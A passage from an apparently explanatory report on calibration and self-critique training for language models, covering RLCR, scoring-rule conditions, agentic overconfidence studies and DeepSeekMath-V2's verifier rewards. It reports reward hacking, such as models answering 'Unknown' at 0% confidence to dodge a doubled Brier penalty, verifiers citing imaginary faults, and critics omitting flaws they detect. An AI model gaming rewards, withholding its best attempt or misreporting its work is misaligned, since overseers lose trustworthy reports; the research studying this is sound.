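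Discrimination, which matters most for choosing which answers to check, improved more modestly, from 0.50 to 0.69. A simpler signal, the average probability that the ordinary model assigned to the words of its own answer, discriminated slightly better on HotpotQA, at 0.72, despite a calibration error of 0.36. On unfamiliar tasks, that signal's discrimination fell to 0.60, while RLCR's was 0.68.

Most of the gain came from the reward, not from the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary model to discuss its doubts before stating a confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip that discussion, its error rose only to 0.09. Just adding "consider where you might be wrong" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to help much, at least with a model of this size.

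After RLCR training, the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar tasks still differed from its actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21). When the model answered the same unfamiliar question several times, it often gave contradictory answers whose confidences added up to more than 100%. The benefit of RLCR varied between models. With the newer Qwen3-8B, the calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23, and discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.58.

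Damani and colleagues ran a separate round of training on mathematics, in which RLCR cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 without loss of accuracy. A separate confidence model was equally well calibrated and better at discriminating between right and wrong answers, scoring 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched it on discrimination when training began with 500 examples of detailed criticism written by a stronger model, but that version's accuracy on unfamiliar tasks was only 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for ordinary RL. It often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this restored most of the lost accuracy.

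Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a larger loss of accuracy when they reran RLCR on mathematics and tested the models on six sets of problems, including harder competition questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 54.8% for RLCR and 56.9% for ordinary RL. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 52.1% against 59.5%, although discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.80. These results are consistent with the algebra, which describes the behaviour that earns the most reward but not how close limited training will come to it. Lee and Lee recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning, and by penalising high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

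Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that judging one's answers is partly a separate skill from producing them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on 100 very hard competition problems. It solved 39.5% of them, slightly more than the 36.1% for ordinary RL, and its discrimination was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for ordinary RL. GPT-5 solved 68%, but its discrimination was only 0.71 when it was simply told to state its confidence. Training also raised the small model's discrimination from 0.56 to 0.70 on SimpleQA, which tests knowledge the model mostly lacks. However, it answered only 5.8% of those questions correctly and was still badly overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.46.

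A single probability also leaves the alternatives unstated. A researcher with a surprising result may want to know that an agent gives 40% to a real effect, 30% to a fault in the data and 30% to chance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to train a model to list several answers with a probability for each. The reward is one point for each correct answer, minus the average Brier score across the list. On a set of medical cases with more than one plausible diagnosis, the trained model's three diagnoses covered more of the plausible ones than three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. However, its first diagnosis was among the plausible ones in 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the ordinary RLCR model.

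### When a wrong answer pays better

A Brier penalty that is too large relative to the point for correctness can reward deliberate errors. If a developer worried about overconfidence doubles the penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. In those cases the model does better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which always earns exactly zero.

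Suppose the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model honestly reports 30% confidence. With the doubled penalty, it earns 1 − 2 × 0.7² = 0.02 if the answer is right and −2 × 0.3² = −0.18 if it is wrong. The expected reward is 0.3 × 0.02 − 0.7 × 0.18 = −0.12, so the model does better to give up on the question. Under the original RLCR reward, the same response has an expected reward of 0.3² = 0.09, so it is worth giving.

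Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking and show that it happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with several rewards and sorted the test questions by difficulty. The doubled penalty had very different effects on different sets of questions:

| Questions | Difficulty | Accuracy, rewarding correctness only | Accuracy, doubled Brier penalty |
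|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | Easy | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| | Medium | 42.5% | 23.2% |
| | Hard | 21.0% | 9.6% |
| DeepMath-103K | Easy | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| | Medium | 39.4% | 0.0% |
| | Hard | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| BigMath | Easy | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| | Medium | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| | Hard | 32.3% | 31.9% |

On the modified HotpotQA questions, accuracy fell by about a sixth on the easy ones and by more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. Some of its outputs were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. With the standard penalty, accuracy on the same questions stayed close to that of ordinary RL, at 63.2%, 41.8% and 20.3%.

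The results on the other two sets are harder to explain. On DeepMath-103K the model abandoned nearly every question, including the easy ones, while on BigMath it kept trying even on hard problems that it usually got wrong. So the incentive rewards the behaviour but doesn't determine whether a model will learn it in a particular training run, and Tan and colleagues leave open what does.

Saying "Unknown" is less harmful than bluffing, and a reader might prefer it. But the model is withholding its best attempt, which would sometimes have been right, while its calibration looks excellent. An agent trained this way could hand in a worthless proof it had made no effort to complete, accurately give it a 0% chance of being correct, and receive a better reward than for a serious attempt with a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues similarly note, in discussing tests, that a model that is always wrong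 and always states 0% has no calibration error.

Tan and colleagues work out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Three conditions must hold.

- Higher confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer and never raises it for a wrong one.
- The two rewards change at matching rates, so that c × f′(c) = −(1 − c) × g′(c), where the dash denotes the rate of change. This makes the true probability the best one to state.
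- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The doubled penalty breaks the last condition. At 0% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 2 = −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a model that reports this confidence does better if its answer is wrong. An honest model with chance p of being right earns p × f(p) + (1 − p) × g(p) on average. When the second condition holds, this average changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so it rises with p as long as right answers earn more than wrong ones at every level of confidence. Checking the lowest confidence is enough because f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the gap between them is smallest there.

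If the Brier penalty has weight k, a right answer given at 0% confidence earns 1 − k, so k must not exceed 1. RLCR sets k to 1, the largest safe value. If k is larger, a model gains by giving up on questions where its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/k.

The logarithmic score, another well-known proper scoring rule, fails the same condition. Its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 0%, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it. Damani and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with the logarithmic score, the model chose an invalid option with 0% confidence nearly every time and got nothing right, while training with RLCR's Brier score led to 34.4% accuracy. The logarithmic version did not fail this way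 on HotpotQA, where it reached 59.5% accuracy. Developers can make the logarithmic score safe by giving it less weight and barring confidences very close to 0% or 100%. Tan and colleagues saw no sign of hacking with the lower weight.

Many rewards meet all three conditions, so developers have some choice about the errors that remain. Some rewards penalize overconfidence more than an equal amount of underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, the trained models leaned towards the error that was penalized less. For research that will inform a decision about releasing a new system, a developer might reasonably prefer a reward that penalizes overconfidence more.

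### Confidence for each sentence

A single probability for a whole paper doesn't help a reviewer much in deciding where to look. If an agent gives its paper a 40% chance of being right, the doubt could be about the data, the statistics or the conclusion. So some researchers train models to attach a confidence to every sentence.

In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model to state its confidence in each sentence of a long factual answer. The model writes a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and a second model scores the sentence's accuracy by comparing it with reference material. The reward rises as the two scores get closer, and it falls especially steeply when the model is confident about a false sentence. This trains the model to give false sentences low scores, so that a reader can find them, but it doesn't penalise the false sentences themselves.

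Zhang and colleagues also developed a version for cases where the second model can't check every new answer during training. They make two copies of an existing answer, one with the second model's scores and the other with random wrong scores, and train the model to prefer the first. In tests with two small models on three sets of questions, training improved calibration, and the models produced scores about 20 times faster than methods that generate many answers and look for disagreements. The trained model can also score a fixed text sentence by sentence, so it could be used on a finished paper.

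Scoring sentences creates new ways for a model to earn a reward without being helpful. For example, it could write only safe, obvious sentences and rate them all highly. Zhang and colleagues therefore include the informativeness of the answer in the reward. The same problem arises when training rewards factual accuracy directly. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes such a reward, with added terms for detail and relevance because the model might otherwise give very short answers. A research agent trained in a similar way might leave out its boldest claims, which are often the ones a reader most needs to evaluate.

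In mathematics, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write its solution in steps and state its confidence in each one. They didn't need to check each step, because the training used only the correctness of the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one. They first multiplied them, which treats errors in different steps as independent. But a wrong solution often contains several related errors, and with multiplication a model can give that solution a suitably low overall confidence without marking any step as doubtful. For example, ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%.

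They then tried using the lowest confidence of any step as the confidence for the whole solution. To express the same 11%, the model now has to give at least one step a confidence of 11%, which points the reader to a specific step. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, this version scored 0.79 at telling right steps from wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for multiplication and 0.62 for the untrained model. The minimum suits a proof, where one false step ruins the result. It suits an empirical paper less well, because a conclusion can be too broad even when every sentence leading up to it is true.

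### The need for reliable labels

All of these methods need a reliable label of right or wrong. The label may apply to a whole answer or a single sentence, and may come from an answer key, a program or another model that has reference material. Without the label, a proper scoring rule can't be calculated because there is no outcome to compare with the stated confidence.

Even in mathematics, good labels take some effort to obtain. Damani and colleagues found that the automatic checker's mistakes could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors may carry over into the confidence a model learns. If the grader can be fooled, the model learns to predict the grader's verdict, which may differ from the truth. Their theory also assumes that every answer is either completely right or completely wrong, but a research paper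 may have a sound experiment and an exaggerated conclusion.

Getting enough labels is also difficult. The HotpotQA training generated 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions, or 640,000 in all. Labelling them took little work because a program could mark all 32 answers to a question against one reference answer. New research has no reference answers. If a paper claims that a test measures honesty, getting one trustworthy label might require another team to repeat the work with its own questions, and each additional paper would need the same effort again.

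Developers could instead train on questions with known answers and hope that the calibration carries over to research. There is some support for this, since RLCR roughly halved calibration error on subjects outside the training data. But those tests also used short questions with known answers, and none required an agent to judge the outcome of hours of its own work. An agent may learn to recognise when it is unsure of a fact without learning to recognise a badly designed experiment.

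## Whether agents can tell that a long piece of work has failed

An agent that is well calibrated on short questions may still misjudge its chance of success on a research project, because a project can fail in more ways than a single answer can. Slight overconfidence about each step can become large overconfidence about the whole project. If a project has 50 steps that must all be right, and each independently has a 97% chance of being right, the project has a 22% chance of success. An agent that believes each step has a 99% chance would estimate 61%. Real agents catch and repair some of their mistakes, so their actual chance of success would be higher than 22%.

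A long piece of work also has to get several things right. A test of honesty, for example, needs questions that don't reveal their purpose, a scoring program that works and a conclusion no broader than the results. Running the program without errors gives evidence only about the program itself.

An agent's finished work also tends to look right to the agent, since it chose steps that seemed right at the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents were overconfident under three ways of asking for their confidence. It suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it.

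### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents judge long work on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The tasks require changing an average of 107 lines of code across about four files, and automatic tests check whether the result works. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, in runs of up to about 15 minutes.

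A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run or change code. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing program. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished change. In a variant of this final review, the estimator was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

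| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after a bug hunt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Discrimination before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Discrimination after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Discrimination after a bug hunt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

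Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern agentic overconfidence, meaning that agents systematically overestimate the chance that an agent like themselves will complete a task with many steps. Across all the methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%. In the ordinary review after the work, 72% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%. A developer who sent a change to a human reviewer only when the estimate fell below 70% would have missed most of the failures.

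The discrimination figures are more surprising because, in all three models, the estimator that read the finished change separated successes from failures slightly worse than the one that read only the task, despite having more information. The differences were not statistically significant. GPT's discrimination had a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. The experiment doesn't show that seeing the work makes discrimination worse, but it also gives no sign that seeing the work helps. Most of the intervals include 0.5, the score for guessing.

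One possible explanation is that coherent work draws attention away from what made the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimator gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on an exact name inside another program that the agent could not look up. After reading the agent's change, which looked plausible, the estimator raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

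A preference for one's own work does not explain the overconfidence. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high. Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

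### Doubt that carries no information

The agents' average estimates of their chance of success fell between the first and last checkpoints, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude, which ended below its true success rate. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". Confidence fell by about as much in the runs that succeeded as in those that failed, so a fall was little evidence that a project was in trouble. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in its successful runs, by 46 points against 38 in its failed ones, so a supervisor who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have stopped some of the better ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its estimates became better at separating successes from failures (discrimination rose from 0.49 to 0.64), but it had only 22 successes, too few to be sure.

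An agent can become better calibrated by doubting all its work more, without getting better at telling which projects have failed. Suppose an agent gives its successful projects an 80% chance of success on average and its failed ones 75%, when only about a third of all its projects succeed. A new prompt that lowers every estimate by 30 points reduces the averages to 50% and 45%, which is much closer to the truth, but leaves the projects in the same order. A different prompt might lower the estimates for successes by 10 points and for failures by 40, to averages of 70% and 35%. Both prompts reduce overconfidence, but only the second separates the failures more clearly from the successes, which helps a reviewer decide what to check.

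To tell these cases apart, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted the estimate made after a bug hunt from each task's ordinary estimate, then averaged the drop separately for successes and failures. For GPT the drop was 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the instruction to look for bugs had lowered the model's estimates about equally whether or not it had succeeded. A developer with a record of past outcomes could get better calibration without the bug hunt. When the researchers statistically adjusted GPT's ordinary estimates to match how often such estimates had proved right, the calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The adjustment doesn't improve discrimination between successes and failures, but for GPT the bug hunt didn't either.

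For the other two models, the drop was larger on failures than on successes, at 18 points against 5 for Gemini and 16 against 8 for Claude. Discrimination rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude. Real fault-finding would produce this pattern, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so it could be due to chance.

In one case where bug hunting worked, a change to a library catalogue added a new identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the rest of the code and gave the change an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the field out of the result, and gave it a 25% chance. The change failed. Bug hunts took almost twice as many steps as ordinary reviews and cost $0.52 a task instead of $0.23, so some of the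 benefit may come from extra reading.

An earlier and larger experiment found that confidence moved the other way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on 499 software tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every use of a tool. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which at first helped them tell successes from failures, but it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures after finishing than after their first step, and models that reason at length before acting did no better than the others.

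The two experiments used different methods, which may explain why one found growing doubt and the other growing confidence. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent how likely it was to succeed, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in a partial record. In both experiments, whether confidence rose or fell did little to predict whether the work would succeed.

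Models remained overconfident even after seeing their own failures. Barkan and colleagues also offered models a series of nine short coding jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and let them see their earlier results. Each job had an even chance of being one the model could do. Some models learned to decline more jobs, but every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%. Their choices were roughly sensible given their estimates, so they earned less than they could have mainly because those estimates were too high.

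### Training agents to predict their own success

Both of these experiments relied on prompts. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) instead trained an agent to predict its own success, using the same Brier penalty as RLCR. There may be many good ways to do a long task, so it is often unclear whether a given step was correct. Hathidara therefore scored the agent's confidence at every step against the final outcome of the attempt.

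In training, the agent, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, does household chores in a text game. After each action, it states the probability that the attempt will succeed. It makes six attempts at each task, and the game marks each attempt as a success or failure. Training then applies the Brier penalty to the probability stated at each step, based on the attempt's final result. The agent also earns a reward for succeeding and, in most versions, a small one for keeping its estimates varied or away from 0% and 100%.

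Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version, and left the success rate at about 20%. Much of that improvement came from learning that failure was common. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that reported the same low confidence at every step would also have looked well calibrated.

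Discrimination is the better test, but it is easy to misread in long tasks. Failed attempts in these games tend to take more steps, so the step count alone predicts failure. Over whole attempts, it did so at least as well as the trained agent. Hathidara therefore looked at the first three steps, where the step count is useless, and found that discrimination rose from 0.69 before training to between 0.74 and 0.79 after. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, between 56% and 66% led to success, compared with 49% before training.

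An agent can discriminate well overall by recognising hard tasks, without noticing how the current attempt is going. For example, it could state an 80% chance of success on every attempt at an easy task and 20% on every attempt at a hard one, yet be unable to say which of six attempts at the same task went wrong. When Hathidara compared only attempts at the same task, discrimination was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after, which was not a measurable improvement. The comparison used 20 or fewer tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, so it could have missed a modest gain. In a second text game, training improved discrimination between attempts at the same task during the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

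To decide which research projects to give an agent, a developer could use the agent's sense of which tasks are hard. But a flag on a finished paper has to reflect what happened in that project, such as a file name that revealed the test, and Hathidara's training showed little sign of teaching agents to notice such things.

The choice of scoring rule made little difference in a separate experiment on recorded online-shopping tasks. Hathidara compared six rewards for stated confidence, and discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.88 with no clear winner, even though one of the six, the absolute-difference penalty, is not a proper scoring rule. Discrimination was 0.56 without any reward for confidence. These results support using some reward for stated confidence, but they don't show that an improper rule would produce accurate probabilities.

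*DualStake* (2026) applies calibration training to agents that search for information over several rounds. The agent states its confidence after each search, and the training covers its confidence in both the evidence and the answer. Calibration improved substantially on eight question sets without a loss of accuracy. These tasks are closer to research than text games are, but they still end in an answer that a program can check.

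A developer can also try to predict an agent's failure without asking it. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small coding agents, the numbers a model computes as it works. Across nine combinations of model and task type, the classifier predicted success with a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for the probabilities the models assigned to their own words. An agent's internal state may therefore contain information about failure that does not reach its output. However, each agent attempted each task only once, so this classifier too may mostly be detecting hard tasks.

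### Forecasts and verdicts on research

One recent model greatly overestimated its ability to solve research problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. The researchers removed those that were badly stated or already solved, which left 87. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its probabilities had a worse Brier score (0.351) than a flat 50% for every problem would have had (0.25).

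The model's ranking of the problems was still useful, with a discrimination of 0.71. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. It typically erred by treating a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as nearly a proof. For example, it gave 90% to a conjecture about minimal surfaces, but its approach ended in a set of inequalities it could not prove.

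The model chose the problems itself, which probably exaggerates the gap between its forecasts and its results, because it would tend to pick problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Once the work was done, it claimed only partial progress on the 75 problems that were still open, and it recorded the obstacle that remained. Separate copies of the model checked each claimed solution, and a computer verified the proofs. An agent can thus be far too optimistic about a project beforehand and still report its failure accurately, at least in a field where a missing step in an argument is definite enough for a checker to find.

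*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent read finished data analyses, including their code. The agent estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses, each with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. The correlation between its estimates and the results of actual repeat runs was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and 0.18 when they contained none. The estimates were therefore least informative when there was no effect, which is when a warning matters most, because any positive finding is then an accident of the analysis. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the repeat runs found.

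The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* seemed to judge their finished papers better. Their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections the human experts later made. But it was milder than the experts, and it listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones. Since both papers were bad, the study can't show whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

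*rTaste* (Kanke, October 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Six models read recent papers on language processing, proposed 415 small experiments and forecast whether each result would pass a threshold they had set. Another agent then ran the experiments. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, better than the 0.240 from forecasting the average pass rate for every experiment. Four models gave probabilities that were too high, while Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low.

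However, agents were not measurably better at predicting the result of an experiment they had designed. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the original paper and the written proposals, forecast about as well. The proposals had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out, so the designer may have had little private knowledge. An agent that predicts results well also can't necessarily tell whether the work is sound, because an experiment can pass its threshold due to a defect.

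### Whether newer models judge better

Newer models have replaced all the ones Kaddour and colleagues and Barkan and colleagues tested, and Hathidara's agent was already small and dated when the work appeared. The most direct evidence of a trend comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues asked 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 to rate their confidence after finishing a task. The recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's.

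Discrimination generally improved on a set of customer-service tasks with fixed rules, but not noticeably on GAIA, a set of more open-ended tasks that involve web searches, files and code. Some of the most recent models did worse on GAIA than older ones. If the GAIA pattern extends to research, newer agents will state more realistic probabilities on average but give reviewers little more help in finding the flawed papers.

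Some of the overconfidence measured in such tests may come from errors in the tests. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service set. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, the models' calibration improved markedly, because a model that correctly solves a task with a faulty answer key looks overconfident.

None of the studies of newer models repeats the comparison of estimates before and after the work, so it is still unknown whether a current agent learns anything about how sound a project is from reading what it has produced.

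## Training a model to find faults in its own work

Telling an agent to look for bugs before it judged its work brought an uncertain improvement at best, so some researchers instead train models to find faults. They want a model to write a useful self-critique, which is its own account of the faults in its work. A self-critique is harder to reward than a stated probability, which an answer key can score, because someone has to judge whether a criticism such as "step four of this argument is wrong" is correct.

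### OpenAI's early critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes language models trained both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise the summaries. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique said it should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them, although some of the extra flaws were trivial.

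The researchers also tested whether a model reports the faults it can detect. They had a model write two summaries in answer to the same question, then compared two methods of choosing the better one. One method used only the model's verdict on whether each summary contained a flaw. The other used the flaws the model described, which people rated for severity. The verdicts led to better choices, so the models were responding to signs of flaws that their critiques left out. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between the two methods did not shrink.

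Part of the gap may arise because a model recognises, for instance, the style of a careless writer without noticing any particular mistake. That would help it rank summaries but give it no specific fault to report, so it would not be withholding anything. The gap also varied with the task. On problems with exact answers, written critiques did worse than verdicts on a logic puzzle but better on addition.

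In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RL to train critic models to find bugs in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, and those ratings supplied the reward. The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. Critics trained only on unaltered code, where nobody knew in advance what was wrong, performed much worse.

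The trained critic caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review. It also reported imaginary bugs and trivial complaints far more often. The two results are connected, because a critic that makes more claims is more likely both to find a real bug and to include a false one. Contractors who started from the critic's list and deleted what they judged wrong caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false claims. However, this takes reviewers' time, which is already scarce.

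### The loophole in rewarding a verdict

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that criticises its own mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier, a model that finds faults in a piece of work and scores it. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The mathematicians gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a broadly correct proof with small errors or omissions, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or gap.

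The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof. If the mathematicians' score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, as long as its answer has the required format. The verifier doesn't need a reference solution, which makes the method relevant to new research.

This reward has a loophole because it depends on the score and not on the list of faults. Suppose a proof fails because step four divides by a quantity that may be zero. A verifier that objects to step two, which is correct, and scores the proof 0 still receives full reward. A reader who acted on this critique would check step two, find nothing wrong and perhaps trust the proof more than before.

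Other verifiers can also earn rewards for bad reasoning. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the verifiers in *ProofVerifier* on 20,904 proofs and rewarded them only for the right verdict. Since the only verdicts are valid and invalid, a guess earns the reward half the time, and training can then reinforce whatever text came before it. Repetitive or broken reasoning appeared in some runs, and training often collapsed within five to ten further steps. The researchers added a second model to detect such text, which then earned no reward. Their largest verifier then judged 82.4% of test proofs correctly, compared with 72.5% before training. But the second model checks only whether the reasoning reads normally, so a fluent description of an imaginary fault can still earn full reward if the verdict is right.

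Shao and colleagues address the loophole with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the faults named by the verifier exist and justify its score. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those ratings. An analysis receives 0 if all the faults it names are imaginary, 0.5 if only some are, and 1 if every named fault is real, the score fits them and the wording is accurate. The verifier's reward then became its mark for scoring accurately multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported only by imaginary faults earns nothing.

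With this reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained as accurate as before. The quality ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the gain may not reflect better analyses.

The meta-verifier penalises imaginary faults but not missed ones. Its instructions are to accept an analysis that finds no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Missing a fault lowers the verifier's reward only when it makes the score wrong. If a proof has two fatal flaws, a verifier that identifies one of them and scores the proof 0 earns full reward. It has no incentive to look for the second, although a reader who wanted to repair the proof would need to know about both.

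### Rewarding a proof and its critique together

The next step was to train a generator, the model that writes the proofs. Shao and colleagues first found that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The generator could improve a proof when given the verifier's criticism, but it did not assess its own work as rigorously as the verifier did.

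In training, the generator writes a proof and then a self-critique that ends in a score. The verifier scores the proof, and the self-critique receives the same two marks that the verifier itself had received in training. Let s be the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score and m the quality of the self-critique, all between 0 and 1. If the output has the required format, the reward is

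R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

The table gives the reward when the self-critique receives a perfect quality mark (m = 1).

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator scores it 1 | Generator scores it 0.5 | Generator scores it 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

In every row, the generator does best by agreeing with the verifier. It earns 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw and nothing for denying it. If it repairs the flaw and correctly calls the resulting proof sound, it earns 1. The generator therefore gains most by finding its mistakes early enough to fix them and admitting whatever it can't fix. Its instructions include the scoring rules and allow it to present a proof with unresolved faults as long as it points them out.

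The table applies to a generator that can tell how good its proof is. When the generator is unsure, the reward can favor calling a proof sound even if it is probably flawed. Suppose a proof has a 40% chance of being sound and otherwise contains a fatal flaw. If the generator calls it sound, the part of the reward for self-critique averages 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. If it reports a fatal flaw, it earns that part only when the proof is flawed and it names a real fault. If it can name a real fault in half of the flawed cases, the average is 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.072. The reward thus discourages the generator from reporting a vague suspicion, which may be the only warning available when it can't identify the fault.

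Even when the generator can always name the fault, the reward depends on the absolute difference between two scores. This kind of penalty encourages a forecaster to round a 60% belief up to 100%, so a self-awarded score of 1 means only that the proof is more likely sound than not.

The formula could also reward giving up. A worthless proof with an obvious, fully admitted flaw always earns 0.24. On a problem that the generator has a 20% chance of solving, a serious attempt whose mistakes it can't locate earns 0.20 on average. The published results show no sign that the model learned to exploit this.

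As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every analysis that reported a fault. They labelled a proof flawed if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave it its lowest score, and sound if the meta-verifier confirmed no reported fault. They sent unclear cases to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in spot checks, but it still labels a flawed proof sound if the verifier misses the flaws every time.

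### What the trained model did with problems it couldn't solve

Shao and colleagues tested self-critique on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, then criticised and revised it until it gave the proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. It did this 32 times for each problem. Average scores rose as the model made more attempts, and the proofs it had rated highest were clearly better than average.

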